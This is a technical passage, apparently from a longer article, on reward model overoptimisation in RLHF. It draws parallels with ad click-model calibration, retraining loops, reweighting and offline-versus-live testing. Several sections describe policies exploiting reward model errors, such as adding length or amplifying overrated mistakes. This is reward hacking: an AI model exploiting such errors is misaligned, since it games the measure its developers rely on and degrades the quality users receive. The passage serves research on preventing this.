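In the best-of-16 example, the score exaggerates every improvement, but the improvements are real. In practice, overoptimisation can make true quality peak and then fall while the score keeps rising. Gao and colleagues measured this in 2022. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold" standard. It labelled 100,000 pairs, and they trained smaller reward models on most of those labels, optimised against the smaller models, and tracked the gold score.

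They write d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. With constants a and b that depend on the reward model, the gain in gold score was close to

best-of-n: d · (a − b · d)

reinforcement learning: d · (a − b · log d).

The constant a describes the early gains and b the later losses. The gain peaks at d = a/(2b) for best-of-n and at d = e^(a/b − 1) for reinforcement learning. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. If a were 1 and b were 0.2, the gain would peak at 1.25 when n is about 1,400 and fall to 1.16 by n = 60,000. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it predicted results up to n = 60,000 well.

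Larger reward models had a smaller b, so they withstood more optimisation. More training data also helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Larger policies gained less from optimisation, but their gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Adding a KL penalty had the same effect as stopping early. It didn't improve the gold score at a given KL divergence, though Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their training settings.

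Their formula implies that a higher score would always mean higher expected quality if the errors were independent of quality and normally distributed. Such errors alone therefore can't explain why quality falls as scores keep rising. Gao and colleagues mainly attribute the fall to responses unlike those in the training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may learn that adding length always helps, and the policy will keep adding words after they have stopped helping. Shrinking the scores can't fix this, because higher scores now go with lower quality.

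Training without a separate reward model doesn't avoid the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's judgments to measure quality and found that the reinforcement learning formula from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* also fits methods such as DPO.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, repeated the best-of-n experiment with newer and larger models. The gold reward model had 70 billion parameters, and the reward models trained on its labels had 0.6 to 4 billion. Their question was how much more true quality a developer can get by collecting more comparisons. In their theoretical model, the gain can't exceed

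σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where σ is the standard deviation of true quality, K is the allowed KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. With p at 1 and no limit on K, 600 comparisons allow a gain of at most 3.8 standard deviations, and 300,000 allow at most 5.2. Collecting 500 times as much data raises the ceiling by only 37%.

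The experiments covered the same range of M, with n up to 8,192. For the smallest reward model, a curve based on √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the best gain, and one based on log M explained 99.0%, so the exact shape is uncertain. A curve based on √M explained only 80.3%, so the returns from increasing M clearly diminish quickly. The pattern held when random noise reversed a third of the labels, though the fit was slightly worse.

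The result also suggests limiting optimisation so that the KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. In best-of-n sampling, the divergence grows with the logarithm of n, the number of responses per prompt, so a developer who doubles the number of comparisons can justify at most about doubling n. Aouad and colleagues didn't test this on human preferences or by training a policy, and leave both to future work.

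### Choosing candidates and producing them

An ad auction chooses among ads that already exist. Best-of-n sampling is similar, because the policy writes its responses before the reward model scores them. Reinforcement learning uses the scores to change which responses the policy writes, so the reward model's errors affect the candidates as well as the choice among them.

The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty shows how much this matters. It multiplies the starting probability of each response by exp(score/β), up to a constant for the prompt. If the score is true quality plus an error, this factor splits in two:

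exp(score/β) = exp(quality/β) · exp(error/β).

Suppose the starting policy makes a certain mistake in one response in a million, and the reward model scores responses with that mistake 2 points too high. Best-of-16 can return such a response at most 16 times in a million. With β at 0.1, the best policy under the penalty multiplies the odds of the mistake by e^20, or about 485 million, so almost every response contains it. Nothing in the reward discourages this, though a real run may never reach that policy, because training can only reinforce mistakes that the policy makes during training.

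Monteiro Paes and colleagues derive an exact formula for the true reward lost in this way, with the error divided by β in an exponent. They add that training on comparisons does little to limit large errors. On a pair that people always judge the same way, the Bradley–Terry loss is 0.0067 at a score gap of 5 and 0.0003 at a gap of 8, so the data provide little basis for choosing between the two gaps. But with β at 1, the extra 3 points multiply the odds of the preferred response over the other by 20.

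The contrast with advertising is only partial, because advertisers can also adapt their ads to the click model, and doing so can save them money. In the yarn example, the second shop pays about 74 cents a click. If a new headline caused the model to wrongly raise its predicted CTR from 10.4% to 15%, the shop would pay only 51 cents. An advertiser who tries many headlines and keeps the cheap ones will end up with some whose CTR the model overestimates, even without knowing how the model works.

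But an advertiser's experiments are much slower than reinforcement learning, where the policy gets an exact score for every response. They also provide data that corrects the click model. Each time the platform shows an overrated ad, it records whether the user clicked, and the model's prediction soon falls. During a typical reinforcement learning run, nobody judges the new responses, so nothing corrects the reward model when it overrates them.

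Reinforcement learning therefore breaks several, but not all, of the assumptions behind Fan and colleagues' correction. The relation between input and label can stay the same, because people's opinion of a given response needn't change when the policy writes it more often. The pool of candidates changes with every update, but a developer could re-estimate λ during training because the correction needs no labels.

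Correcting the scores is harder once training has made the candidates depend on the reward model's errors. The correction pulls scores towards the average of the pool, so it relies on that average being right. If training has raised the average score by 3 points and true quality by only 1, the corrected scores will still be 2 points too high on average. Training the reward model twice won't reveal errors that both versions share, and Eisenstein and colleagues found shared errors even among models with different pretraining. The assumption of a normal distribution is also least likely to hold for the unusual responses that reinforcement learning tends to produce.

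To correct the average, a developer needs new judgments of the responses the policy now writes. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) simulated four rounds of collecting new judgments with small models and found that overoptimisation decreased but didn't disappear.

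## Retraining on data the system chose itself

Ad platforms retrain their click models constantly, because every ad they show produces a new label. But a platform only gets labels for the ads it shows, and it chooses those ads using the model it is trying to correct. As a result, the model's predictions can stay wrong however much data arrives.

### What fresh data is worth

He, Pan and colleagues at Facebook found that training a click model daily instead of weekly lowered its normalized entropy by about 1%. Anil and colleagues at Google train their model continuously and leave out old data partly because it becomes less relevant to future searches.

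Fresh labels can matter much more for a reward model, as the low accuracy of Nie and colleagues' models on each new batch suggests.

Click models and reward models also need different retraining schedules. Click rates keep changing whatever the platform does, so it makes sense to retrain a click model at fixed intervals. A reward model probably goes out of date mainly because training changes the policy, so its developer should retrain it when the policy has changed a lot, however long that takes.

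### A correction that changes its own data

*On Calibrated Predictions for Auction Selection Mechanisms* (McMahan and Muralidharan, 2012) studies what happens when a platform repeatedly adjusts its predictions to match the clicks it observes. In the paper's model, an already trained click predictor groups ads by raw prediction, and a recalibration map gives each group a corrected click-through rate (CTR). The platform shows every ad whose bid times corrected CTR is at least 1, the cost of showing an ad. It then measures each group's click rate, uses that as the new corrected CTR, and repeats.

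Suppose one group contains two ads for the same search. The first has a true CTR of 70% and a bid of 4, and the second has a true CTR of 10% and a bid of 2. If the platform predicts a CTR of 70% for both, their values (predicted CTR times bid) are 2.8 and 1.4, so it shows both and observes an average CTR of 40%. If it then predicts 40% for both, the values are 1.6 and 0.8, so it shows only the first ad and observes a CTR of 70%.

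| Prediction | Ads shown | Observed click rate | Value per search, after costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | Both | 40% | 1.0 |
| 40% | First only | 70% | 1.8 |

The platform will switch between these two predictions forever. No other prediction matches the resulting click rate either, because the platform shows both ads if it predicts 50% or more, only the first if it predicts from 25% to just under 50%, and neither if it predicts less. The example assumes that the platform measures every click rate exactly, so more data wouldn't help. The platform earns most when it predicts 40%, although the ad it then shows gets clicks 70% of the time.

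Keeping the old data stops the prediction from jumping, but the prediction is still wrong. If the platform pools every click it has logged, its prediction settles near 50%. When the prediction is slightly below 50%, the platform shows only the first ad and the pooled rate rises, and when it is slightly above, the platform shows both ads and the rate falls. The prediction matches the click rate over the whole log, but not the rate at any given moment, which is either 70% or 40%.

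### Calibrated predictions that lose money

McMahan and Muralidharan call a map self-calibrated if it is calibrated on the ads that the platform shows when it uses that map. Some problems have many self-calibrated maps that differ greatly in value. In one example, four ads in the same group have CTRs of 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, and bids of 10, 6.67, 5 and 4. A prediction of 10% shows only the first ad, which gets clicks 10% of the time and earns nothing after costs. A prediction of 25% shows all four, which average 25% and earn 1.43 in total after costs. Both predictions match the click rates in the data the platform collects when using them, so a platform that starts at 10% has no reason to change. The number of self-calibrated maps grows exponentially with the number of separate searches, so the platform can't try them all.

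Recalibration can also replace a profitable prediction with one that earns nothing. Suppose a group contains one ad with a bid of 2 and a CTR of 50%, 100 ads with a bid of 1.9 that everyone clicks, and 100 ads with a bid of 1.8 that nobody clicks. With a prediction of 54%, the platform shows the ads with bids of 2 and 1.9 and earns 90. The observed click rate is 99.5%, so the platform raises its prediction to match. It then shows all 201 ads, loses 10, and observes a click rate of 50%. It lowers its prediction to 50% and shows only the ad with a bid of 2, which earns nothing. The process stops there because that ad gets clicks half the time, which matches the prediction.

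These failures need the bid to carry information that the prediction lacks. In the two-ad example, the higher bid belongs to the ad with the higher CTR, so raising or lowering the threshold changes the average CTR of the ads that pass it. McMahan and Muralidharan prove that a calibrated map can also maximise value if

average CTR given the prediction, the bid and the query = average CTR given the prediction alone.

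Under this condition, choosing ads by bid doesn't change the average CTR of the ads with a given prediction. A weaker condition that leaves out the query is enough for a platform that shows every ad above a threshold. When there is room for only one ad, finding the map with the highest value is NP-hard in general, even if the platform knows every true CTR. Under the full condition, though, the calibrated map has the highest value.

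McMahan and Muralidharan call the condition strong but not unrealistic, because click models already use the query, and advertisers know less than the platform does. But real click models may not meet it. On Tencent's ads, Pan and colleagues found an average error of about 25% per ad even after fitting a single map, so the ad's identity held information that the prediction missed. If bids reflect any of that information, the condition fails. The best fix is a click model that separates the two ads. With predictions of 70% and 10%, the platform shows only the first ad, and both predictions are correct.

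### The same loop with a reward model

A similar loop arises when a developer trains a policy against a reward model, asks people to compare the policy's responses, and retrains the reward model on their answers. Keeping one fixed dataset avoids the loop, but then the developer never finds out what people think of the new responses.

Reward models have no bids, which removes one cause of the problem. If two responses to a prompt have the same score, best-of-n and the best policy under a KL penalty both preserve their relative frequency under the starting policy. So within a single prompt, selection depends only on the score, and the average quality of responses with a given score stays the same.

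This stops being true across prompts. Suppose a crude reward model gives every list a bonus of 3 points, whatever the prompt. The starting policy writes lists in half of its recipes and 1% of its condolence letters. With β at 1, the bonus multiplies the odds of a list by about 20, so lists appear in 95% of recipes and 17% of letters. If the two prompts are equally common, the share of lists that come from letters rises from 2% to 15%. If people prefer a list to a fixed reference response 80% of the time for recipes and 20% for letters, the average win rate of lists falls from 79% to 71%. The developer's measurement of a list's value therefore depends on the bonus that the reward model gave it. A reward model that accounts for the prompt well would avoid this, just as a good click model makes the bid uninformative.

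Changing the candidates causes a different problem, which McMahan and Muralidharan's model doesn't have because its set of ads is fixed. Suppose two responses differ in length by 100 words. People choose the longer one 73% of the time if both are under 300 words, and the shorter one 73% of the time if both are over 300. The reward model can only learn a fixed bonus per 100 words.

1. The starting policy writes 100 to 300 words. The reward model learns a bonus of 1 point per 100 words, which is perfectly calibrated on these pairs.
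2. Training moves the policy to 400 to 600 words. The reward model predicts that people will choose the longer response 73% of the time, but they do so only 27% of the time.
3. The developer retrains on the new pairs alone. The bonus becomes −1, which is again perfectly calibrated, and the next policy writes very short answers.
4. People now prefer the longer responses again, and the cycle restarts.

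If the developer pools equal numbers of pairs from the two ranges, the longer response wins half the time overall and the bonus becomes zero. That stops the cycle, but the reward no longer depends on length. A more flexible reward model could learn from the same pooled data that the best length is about 300 words. The developer therefore needs labels on both sides of that length and a model whose reward can rise up to it and fall beyond it.

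The loop also corrects overestimates better than underestimates. If the reward model overrates a style, the policy writes more of it, people judge it, and the next reward model lowers its score. If the reward model underrates a style, the policy stops writing it, so people have no new examples to label. An underrated joke or a blunt one-line answer can disappear while the reward model looks well calibrated on everything the policy still writes. The four-ad example has the same flaw, because the platform gets no click data on ads it doesn't show.

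### What repeated rounds have achieved

Bai and colleagues began retraining in rounds because they thought their reward model had too little data at high scores to be reliable there. A policy trained to get high scores should produce more of that data. They also worried that reinforcement learning makes a policy's responses less varied, which would narrow the next dataset, so they had crowdworkers compare responses from several versions of the policy at once, including versions from earlier rounds.

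Crowdworkers clearly preferred the resulting models to ones trained without the weekly rounds. The resulting models also had about 20% more preference data and better training settings, so Bai and colleagues ran a controlled experiment with two policies. The first used a reward model trained on about 44,000 comparisons of the earliest models' responses. The second used one trained on the same number of comparisons, split evenly among the earliest models, best-of-n and the weekly rounds. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second policy.

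This is good evidence that better responses make better training data. It doesn't isolate the effect of the weekly rounds, because a third of the second dataset came from best-of-n. It also doesn't show that the rounds fixed calibration at high scores, and crowdworkers' choices still showed less improvement than the final reward model predicted.

Wolf and colleagues tested more of the choices involved, using a reward model with 7 billion parameters in place of human judges. In each of four rounds, this model labelled pairs of responses to 1,000 instructions, and the labels were used to train a reward model with only 70 million parameters. A policy with 410 million parameters was then trained against the smaller reward model. Most results are averages over eight runs.

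| Choice between rounds | Options | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Which labels to train on | All so far, an equal-sized sample of them, or only the newest | Using all of them was clearly best |
| Which reward model to use | The newest, the mean or minimum of all so far, or one with averaged weights | Little difference with small reward models |
| Where to restart the policy | The original policy, the latest one, or a point in between | The original policy was the most reliable |

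Much of the advantage of using all the labels probably came from training on up to four times as many. The equal-sized sample was only slightly better than the newest labels alone. When the policy restarted from the original each time, even the newest labels alone gave much better results than a single round, so the back-and-forth in the length example didn't appear. With a larger reward model of 160 million parameters, the mean and the minimum did nearly as well as pooling all the labels.

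Restarting from the latest policy worked badly because overoptimised policies were hard to repair. The average true reward stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds, even though the reward model had new labels. Starting from a point between the original and latest policies improved the average steadily but did not fix the worst runs. Restarting from the original policy discards useful progress along with faults that the policy might not unlearn.

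In the first round, the policies' true reward fell below zero when the KL divergence passed about 200. After four rounds with the original policy as the starting point, true reward stayed positive even beyond that point. Most of the gains came in the first three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth in every setting.

The simulated judge's standards never changed, so old labels stayed correct, which favours keeping them all. Human judges' standards may change. Nie and colleagues credit consistent annotation guidelines for how well their old and new batches worked together. A team that changes its guidelines should relabel a few hundred old pairs before deciding whether to keep the rest.

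### Collecting labels in smaller batches

*Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an extreme version of the loop, which updates the reward model and the policy after every comparison. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) argues for this kind of active data collection, because a reward model trained on a fixed dataset can learn only what the responses in that dataset cover.

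Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, measured how much this saves. They trained a policy with 9 billion parameters and simulated human choices with a reward model built on a much larger language model. They compared four ways of collecting labels:

- **Offline:** collect all the labels on the starting policy's responses, then train once.
- **Periodic:** after every 400 batches of 64 labels, retrain both models from their starting points on all the data so far, and use the new policy to write the next responses.
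- **Online:** adjust both models slightly after every batch of 64.
- **Information-directed:** do the same, but also model the uncertainty in the rewards and use it to choose which responses to compare.

The information-directed method needed fewer than 20,000 labels to match what offline training achieved with 200,000. Asghari and colleagues expect it to match a billion offline labels with a million, an extrapolation far beyond their data. In the periodic method, shorter periods help more but require training from scratch more often. One period is 25,600 labels, slightly more than Bai and colleagues collected in all their weekly rounds.

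Earlier online methods improved for a while and then collapsed. Asghari and colleagues prevented this by adding a small positive constant ε to the training signal for each response:

signal = P(this response beats the other) − 1/2 + ε.

The reward model supplies the probability, so the signal depends on how well calibrated its score gaps are. But the signal levels off at large gaps. Raising a gap from 5 to 8 changes the signal by less than 0.01, so an exaggerated gap does less harm here than it would if the raw score were the reward.

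The experiment supports collecting labels in small batches, although the simulated rater answered immediately and its standards never changed. Human labelling might still be fast enough for this. At Bai and colleagues' pace of about 4,400 comparisons a week, a batch of 64 would fill roughly every two and a half hours.

In a chat, the policy also influences the prompts, because each prompt includes the policy's earlier messages. Nie and colleagues trained copies of the same starting model on prompts from conversations with either the latest version or older versions. In a live test, the newer prompts raised one measure of engagement by 10.6% and another by 1.6%. A developer who keeps the reward model up to date but reuses old conversations as prompts may therefore lose much of the benefit.

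*General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) objects that the usual loop relies on the policy's own randomness to find informative responses, which wastes labels. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* describes one remedy, which trains the reward model to minimise

preference loss − α · (highest value that any policy could achieve under this reward model),

with the value measured relative to a fixed policy. Where the labels leave a score uncertain, the second term pushes it up, so the policy tries that kind of response and people get to judge it. This makes the reward model deliberately too optimistic about responses it knows little about. A developer who also needs calibrated scores, for example to decide when to abstain, should train a second reward model without this term.

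### Randomised ads and reweighting

Ad platforms can learn more directly about ads they would normally leave out by showing some of them at random and recording the probability of each showing. In the earlier example, two ads share a prediction of 40%, and the platform shows only the first. Suppose it also shows the second in a random 10% of searches. After 1,000 searches, the first ad has 1,000 showings and 700 clicks, and the second has 100 showings and 10 clicks. Each showing of the second ad had a 10% probability, so it counts ten times. The weighted click rate is (700 + 100) / (1,000 + 1,000), or 40%.

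This estimate no longer depends on which ads the map favours, so the prediction stays at 40% and the cycle ends. The prediction is right for the pool of candidates but still wrong for the ad that appears most often. The randomised showings are more useful for revealing that the two ads have very different CTRs and need separate predictions. McMahan and Muralidharan suggest randomised experiments to test whether their condition holds.

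Each showing of the second ad loses 0.8, so the 100 showings lose 80, or about 4% of the 1,800 that the first ad earns. Showing the second ad in only 1% of searches would reduce the loss to about 0.4%, but the ad would then have 10 showings, each counting 100 times, and a 35% chance of getting no clicks.

*Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (2012) uses the same idea to estimate how a new rule would have performed on old data:

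estimated clicks per page = (1/n) Σ_i y_i · P_new(i) / P_old(i).

Here y_i is the number of clicks on page i, and the fraction compares the probability of the system's random choice on that page under the new and old rules. In an experiment on the Bing search engine, the random choice was a multiplier on the reserve, the minimum score an ad needs to appear above the search results. The multiplier averaged 1 and was between 0.52 and 1.74 on 95% of pages. The researchers collected data on 22 million result pages over five weeks and estimated what would have happened with other reserves. They also ran a separate group of pages with reserves about 18% lower, whose results closely matched the estimate.

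The randomisation slightly increased the number of ads above the results, but had no significant effect on clicks or revenue. One set of data was then enough to answer many questions about different reserves, including ones that varied by query.

The method works poorly when the new rule often makes choices that were rare under the old one, because a few pages then get very large weights. The researchers dropped pages with weights above a limit and calculated how far the missing pages could shift the estimate. The platform needs to randomise more widely if that possible shift is large, and needs more data if ordinary sampling error is the larger problem. Randomising more things at once also takes more data. The estimates leave out slow effects, such as users learning to ignore the ads.

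### Reweighting old preference pairs

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* applies this reweighting to reward models. It multiplies the loss on each old pair by

w = [π_now(A) / π_old(A)] · [π_now(B) / π_old(B)],

where π_old is the policy that wrote the two responses and π_now is the current one. Pairs that the current policy would be likely to write count for more. The method needs no new labels or responses, and it needs no extra randomisation, because a language model already samples at random and can compute the probability of any response. It assumes that people would still judge each old pair the same way, so it corrects for covariate shift but not for concept drift.

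The method retrains the reward model after a fixed number of policy updates, although in theory the model needs reweighting after every update. The method beat standard reinforcement learning, DPO and two related methods on a summarisation task and a chatbot task.

The weights can become extreme because the probability of a response is a product over all its tokens. If the current policy gives each token of a 200-token response a 5% higher probability, the ratio for that response is about 17,000. For a pair of such responses, w is about 300 million. Raising the weights to a power between 0 and 1 makes them less extreme. A power of 0.1 reduces 300 million to about 7, but it also removes most of the correction.

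Reweighting also can't supply responses that are missing from the data. If the starting policy makes a certain mistake once in a million responses, a set of 50,000 pairs will probably contain no examples of it. If the current policy makes that mistake often, the developer needs new labels.

### Choosing responses at random for labelling

A developer collecting new labels can record selection probabilities in the same way. For each prompt, Asghari and colleagues' online method drew 16 responses and sent two of them, chosen at random, for labelling. There are 120 possible pairs, and the top-scoring response, which best-of-16 would return, is in 15 of them. If 4,400 labels a week all went to random pairs, only about 550 would involve that response.

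The developer could instead use half of the labels to compare the top-scoring response with a random other one, and the other half to compare random pairs. About 2,475 labels would then involve the top-scoring response. To estimate accuracy over all pairs, the developer would weight the pairs with that response by 0.22 and the rest by 2. The estimate would be about as precise as one from 2,475 random labels. The developer would get 4.5 times as much data on the responses that matter most, but the margin of error for accuracy over all pairs would be about a third wider.

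Random pairs from the current policy can't show that the reward model underrates a style the policy has stopped using. To detect this, the developer could take 10% of the pairs from the starting policy. With 440 such pairs a week, the margin of error for the reward model's accuracy on them would be about 4.3 points. The margin on the current policy's pairs would rise only from 1.35 to 1.43 points. In the length example, the new batch would still contain short responses, which would show that people like longer answers only up to a point.

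Mixing the two sources also limits the weights. The developer computes each weight by dividing the pair's probability under the policy being represented by its probability under the mixture. If 10% of the pairs come from the starting policy and the rest from the current one, no pair needs a weight above 10 to represent the starting policy, or above 1.11 to represent the current one.

This kind of exploration is also easier to justify here than in advertising. A randomised ad displaces a better one on a real user's page, whereas a weak response sent to a paid labeller costs only the labeller's fee. Both policies may still fail to produce the responses that most fool the reward model. Bai and colleagues' reward model made its worst known error on a false answer written by a person. Some responses by people and other language models are therefore worth including, even though the developer can't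 reweight them without knowing how likely they were to appear.

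## From offline scores to live tests

Tests on saved data can show that a new model predicts better than the old one, but not that the whole system works better, because the new model will choose different ads or train a different policy. Ad platforms therefore treat a good offline score as a reason to run a live test, in which some real users get the new version.

### A better click model that got fewer clicks

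*Predictive Model Performance* (Yi, Chen and colleagues, 2013) describes a click model for Microsoft's Bing search engine that scored much better offline than the model it was meant to replace. Its AUC was 8.6% higher, and its relative information gain (RIG), which is 1 minus the normalized entropy, was 19.5% higher. But in a live test, users clicked on about 10% fewer ads per search page with the new model.

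The new model overestimated click-through rates (CTRs), mostly for ads with low predictions. Suppose one ad has a true CTR of 0.5% and a bid of $2, and another has a true CTR of 1.5% and a bid of $1. Showing the first is worth 1 cent and showing the second 1.5 cents, so the second should win. If the model doubles the first ad's prediction to 1%, that ad wins at an estimated 2 cents, and clicks per 1,000 searches fall from 15 to 5. Overestimating an ad with a high CTR does less harm, because that ad would probably have won anyway.

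AUC can miss this error because it covers the whole range of predictions, including those for ads that the system would almost never show. In one of Yi and colleagues' examples, a model correctly predicts a 0.01% CTR for the ads least likely to get clicks. They then add about nine million showings without clicks to that group. This makes the prediction ten times too high, yet the AUC rises from 0.919 to 0.954.

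### Offline metrics that track live results

One remedy is to choose an offline metric for its record of predicting live results. At Bing, Yi and colleagues found AUC most reliable when they measured it only on ads above the search results, where most of the clicks are. In 2013, McMahan and colleagues at Google used AUC over all ads and considered a 1% reduction in 1 − AUC large. By 2022, Google was computing AUC within each query because this tracked its business metrics well.

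The difference matters because ads compete only with other ads in the same search. The exact model in the phone and computer example has an overall AUC of 0.64, but it predicts the same rate for every ad in a search because they all appear on the same device. Its AUC within each search is therefore 0.5, so it can't help choose between ads.

Yi and colleagues' other remedy is to simulate the auction by rerunning old searches with the new model's predictions to see which ads would have won. If the log contains the same ad for the same query in the same position, they use its past click rate. If the ad appeared in a different position, they adjust the rate for the change. If the log doesn't contain that ad for that query, they use the average click rate for the position.

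| | AUC | RIG | Clicks per search page, simulated | Clicks per search page, live |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model that failed its live test | +8.6% | +19.5% | Not reported | −10% |
| Model tuned with the simulator | +0.2% | +78% | +40% | +39% |

The simulation predicted the second model's live result almost exactly, even though the model's AUC had barely changed. Yi and colleagues had also used the simulator to choose the auction's settings, so better predictions alone don't explain the 39%. The method is weakest for ads that aren't in the log, because the simulator treats them as average when the old model may have been right to leave them out.

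Reward model developers can't copy this method directly. The same ad appears in many searches, but a new policy mostly writes responses nobody has seen, so there are usually no past reactions to look up. The nearest substitute is a second reward model, which may make the same mistakes as the first.

### Small tests, gradual release and control groups

In the live tests Yi and colleagues describe, the platform runs two systems that are identical except for the model. It assigns users at random and sends each system a fixed share of traffic over the same period, so a holiday or a news event affects both groups alike. It then checks whether differences in measures such as clicks, searches per user and revenue per search are statistically significant.

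Detecting a small improvement takes a large test. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the click rate from 2.00% to 2.02%, a test needs about 7.7 million showings in each group. A large search engine can get that many from a small share of its traffic, but a bad model still costs revenue and annoys users while the test runs. Wang, Gao and colleagues, in *How well do offline metrics predict online performance of product ranking models*, add that a search engine can test only a few ranking models live. Teams therefore still have to use offline scores to eliminate most of the candidates.

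A gradual release continues the comparison after the first test. The platform might expand from 1% of users to 5%, then 25%, and stop if a measure gets worse. This limits the damage from a fault that the small test missed and can reveal problems that appear only at scale, such as advertisers changing their bids.

A long-running control group stays on the old version for months after everyone else has moved to the new one. Comparing the two groups can reveal slow effects, such as users learning to ignore ads. It also corrects an overestimate that builds up over many launches. If a platform launches only the changes with the best test results, some of those results will be partly luck, for the same reason that the top-ranked ad tends to be overrated. Ten launches that each appeared to add 1% may together add much less than 10%, and the platform can measure the actual gain by comparing users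 who received all ten with a control group that received none.

### Gains that vanish on retraining

A live test evaluates one trained network, and the next training run may produce a different one. Anil and colleagues warn that an experimental model can look beneficial and then lose its advantage when engineers retrain and deploy it. One cause is chance differences between training runs. Deployment adds to these differences because the ads a model selects become part of its later training data.

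Google uses the relative prediction difference between two identically trained models, which can reach 20%, as a warning sign of poor reproducibility. Measuring it takes only two training runs, whereas a standard deviation would take many. Anil and colleagues found that reducing the difference was enough to make important business metrics more reproducible.

Standard remedies, such as starting the network from the same weights each time, didn't solve the problem. Averaging three networks helped, and anti-distillation, which pushes the networks' outputs apart during training, reduced the difference to 10%. But an average of several networks was less accurate than one larger network that took the same compute to run, and averaging made the system harder to maintain.

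A better solution came from the activation function, which each layer applies to its intermediate results. The usual choice, ReLU, returns 0 for negative inputs and leaves positive ones unchanged, so its slope jumps at zero. Google replaced the corner with a curve of half-width b:

f(z) = 0 if z ≤ −b; (z + b)² / (4b) if −b < z < b; z if z ≥ b.

This let Google launch a single network instead of an average of several, and accuracy rose by 0.1%.

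A reward model usually starts from a finished language model, so its developer can't easily change the activation function. But the developer can train it more than once, and published studies vary in whether they do. Eisenstein and colleagues trained 25 reward models per size for each task, and Wolf and colleagues averaged most results over eight runs. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) trained reward models with different seeds and settings, but they compared base models and training data using the best result for each combination. A combination that gets more runs will then look better even if it isn't. If luck gives the scores a standard deviation of 1 point, the best of five runs will be about 1.2 points above the average run.

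### How well benchmarks predict the trained policy

Developers rarely have time to train a policy against every candidate reward model, so they usually choose one by its benchmark score. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) tested this practice with real users. They used each of nine reward models to score 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts. For each reward model, they paired the top-scoring response to each prompt with a lower-ranked one, then trained a copy of the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model on these pairs with DPO. Visitors to Chatbot Arena compared the resulting policies without knowing which was which, and cast 12,190 votes in six days.

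The best policy scored 1216 and the worst 1172, a difference that implies a win rate of about 56%. The starting model scored 1178, so training with some of the reward models produced no measurable improvement. The largest of the nine reward models, with 340 billion parameters, produced the lowest-scoring policy.

Frick and colleagues then checked which offline measures would have predicted these results. Their benchmark reached a correlation of 0.77, and the best predictor was plain pairwise accuracy on human votes. A reward model's accuracy in ranking 20 well-known language models had almost no relation to how well the policy it produced performed. Scores on the original RewardBench were negatively correlated with the results, but the nine reward models had been chosen partly for doing well on it, which left little variation in their scores for a correlation to measure.

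A reward model's performance in its weakest categories was more informative than its average, with a correlation of up to 0.80. Frick and colleagues suggest that a policy can exploit a weakness in any one domain. This supports checking each slice of the data separately, as ad platforms do.

These correlations are uncertain. With nine policies, a measured correlation of 0.77 is compatible with a true value from about 0.2 to 0.95. Frick and colleagues also compared many metrics, and the best of many noisy correlations is likely to be higher than its true value. They trained one policy for each reward model, so the margins of error on the Arena scores account for random variation in the voting but not in the training.

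Malik and colleagues had many more reward models, at least for best-of-n. They used 113 to pick the best of 16 responses to prompts from seven tests of skills such as maths, coding and factual knowledge. The correlation between a reward model's benchmark score and the quality of its picks was 0.87.

In reinforcement learning, by contrast, a higher benchmark score made little difference once a reward model met a modest standard. Malik and colleagues trained policies against 17 reward models with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The starting policy averaged 54.1 on nine tests, and a comparable policy trained with DPO averaged 60.3. Poor reward models produced poor policies, but reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 all produced policies at about the DPO level.

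Some reward models with top scores barely improved the policy. They had started from a different version of the language model than the policy had, or had been trained on different kinds of prompts. The mismatch in starting model hurt results the most, and changing the strength of the KL penalty didn't fix it. Malik and colleagues advise developers to train their own model with the recipe of a high-scoring reward model, instead of downloading the finished reward model.

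### Why an accurate reward model can teach slowly

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) offers a theoretical reason for results like these. It proves that if a reward model gives similar scores to a policy's current responses, both the reward and the true quality will rise slowly. Accuracy doesn't prevent this, because it depends on the order of the scores, not their spread.

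Suppose a policy writes responses A and B equally often. Each update then changes the log-odds of A in proportion to

P(A) · P(B) · [r(A) − r(B)].

One reward model always scores the better response higher, but by only 0.1 points. Another has gaps of 2 points and ranks the responses wrongly on 10% of prompts. Its average gap in favour of the better response is 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 2, or 1.6 points, compared with 0.1 for the first. The policy therefore improves 16 times as fast at the start when trained with the less accurate model, although it is pushed towards the worse response on a tenth of the prompts.

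If every gap is too small by the same factor, the developer can multiply all the scores by that factor. That doesn't work when the gaps are small only for the responses that one policy writes. Razin and colleagues prove that, for this reason, different starting policies can need different reward models. The result fits Malik and colleagues' finding about mismatched starting models, but doesn't prove that low variance caused it.

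Calibration can therefore slow training. Dividing an overconfident model's gaps by 1.6 makes its probabilities more accurate, but also makes each update smaller. GRPO avoids the slowdown because it divides rewards by each group's standard deviation.

None of these experiments shows whether better calibration leads to a better policy. Best-of-16 uses only the order of the scores, and Frick and colleagues also used only the order to build their training pairs. Malik and colleagues' benchmark has a category called Ties, which tests whether a reward model's score gap between right and wrong answers is larger than its gaps among right answers. Ties scores correlated less well with best-of-16 results than scores in most other categories did, but that skill mattered little in the seven tests. Thies and colleagues leave the effect of calibration on trained policies to future work.

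### Two checks before a live test

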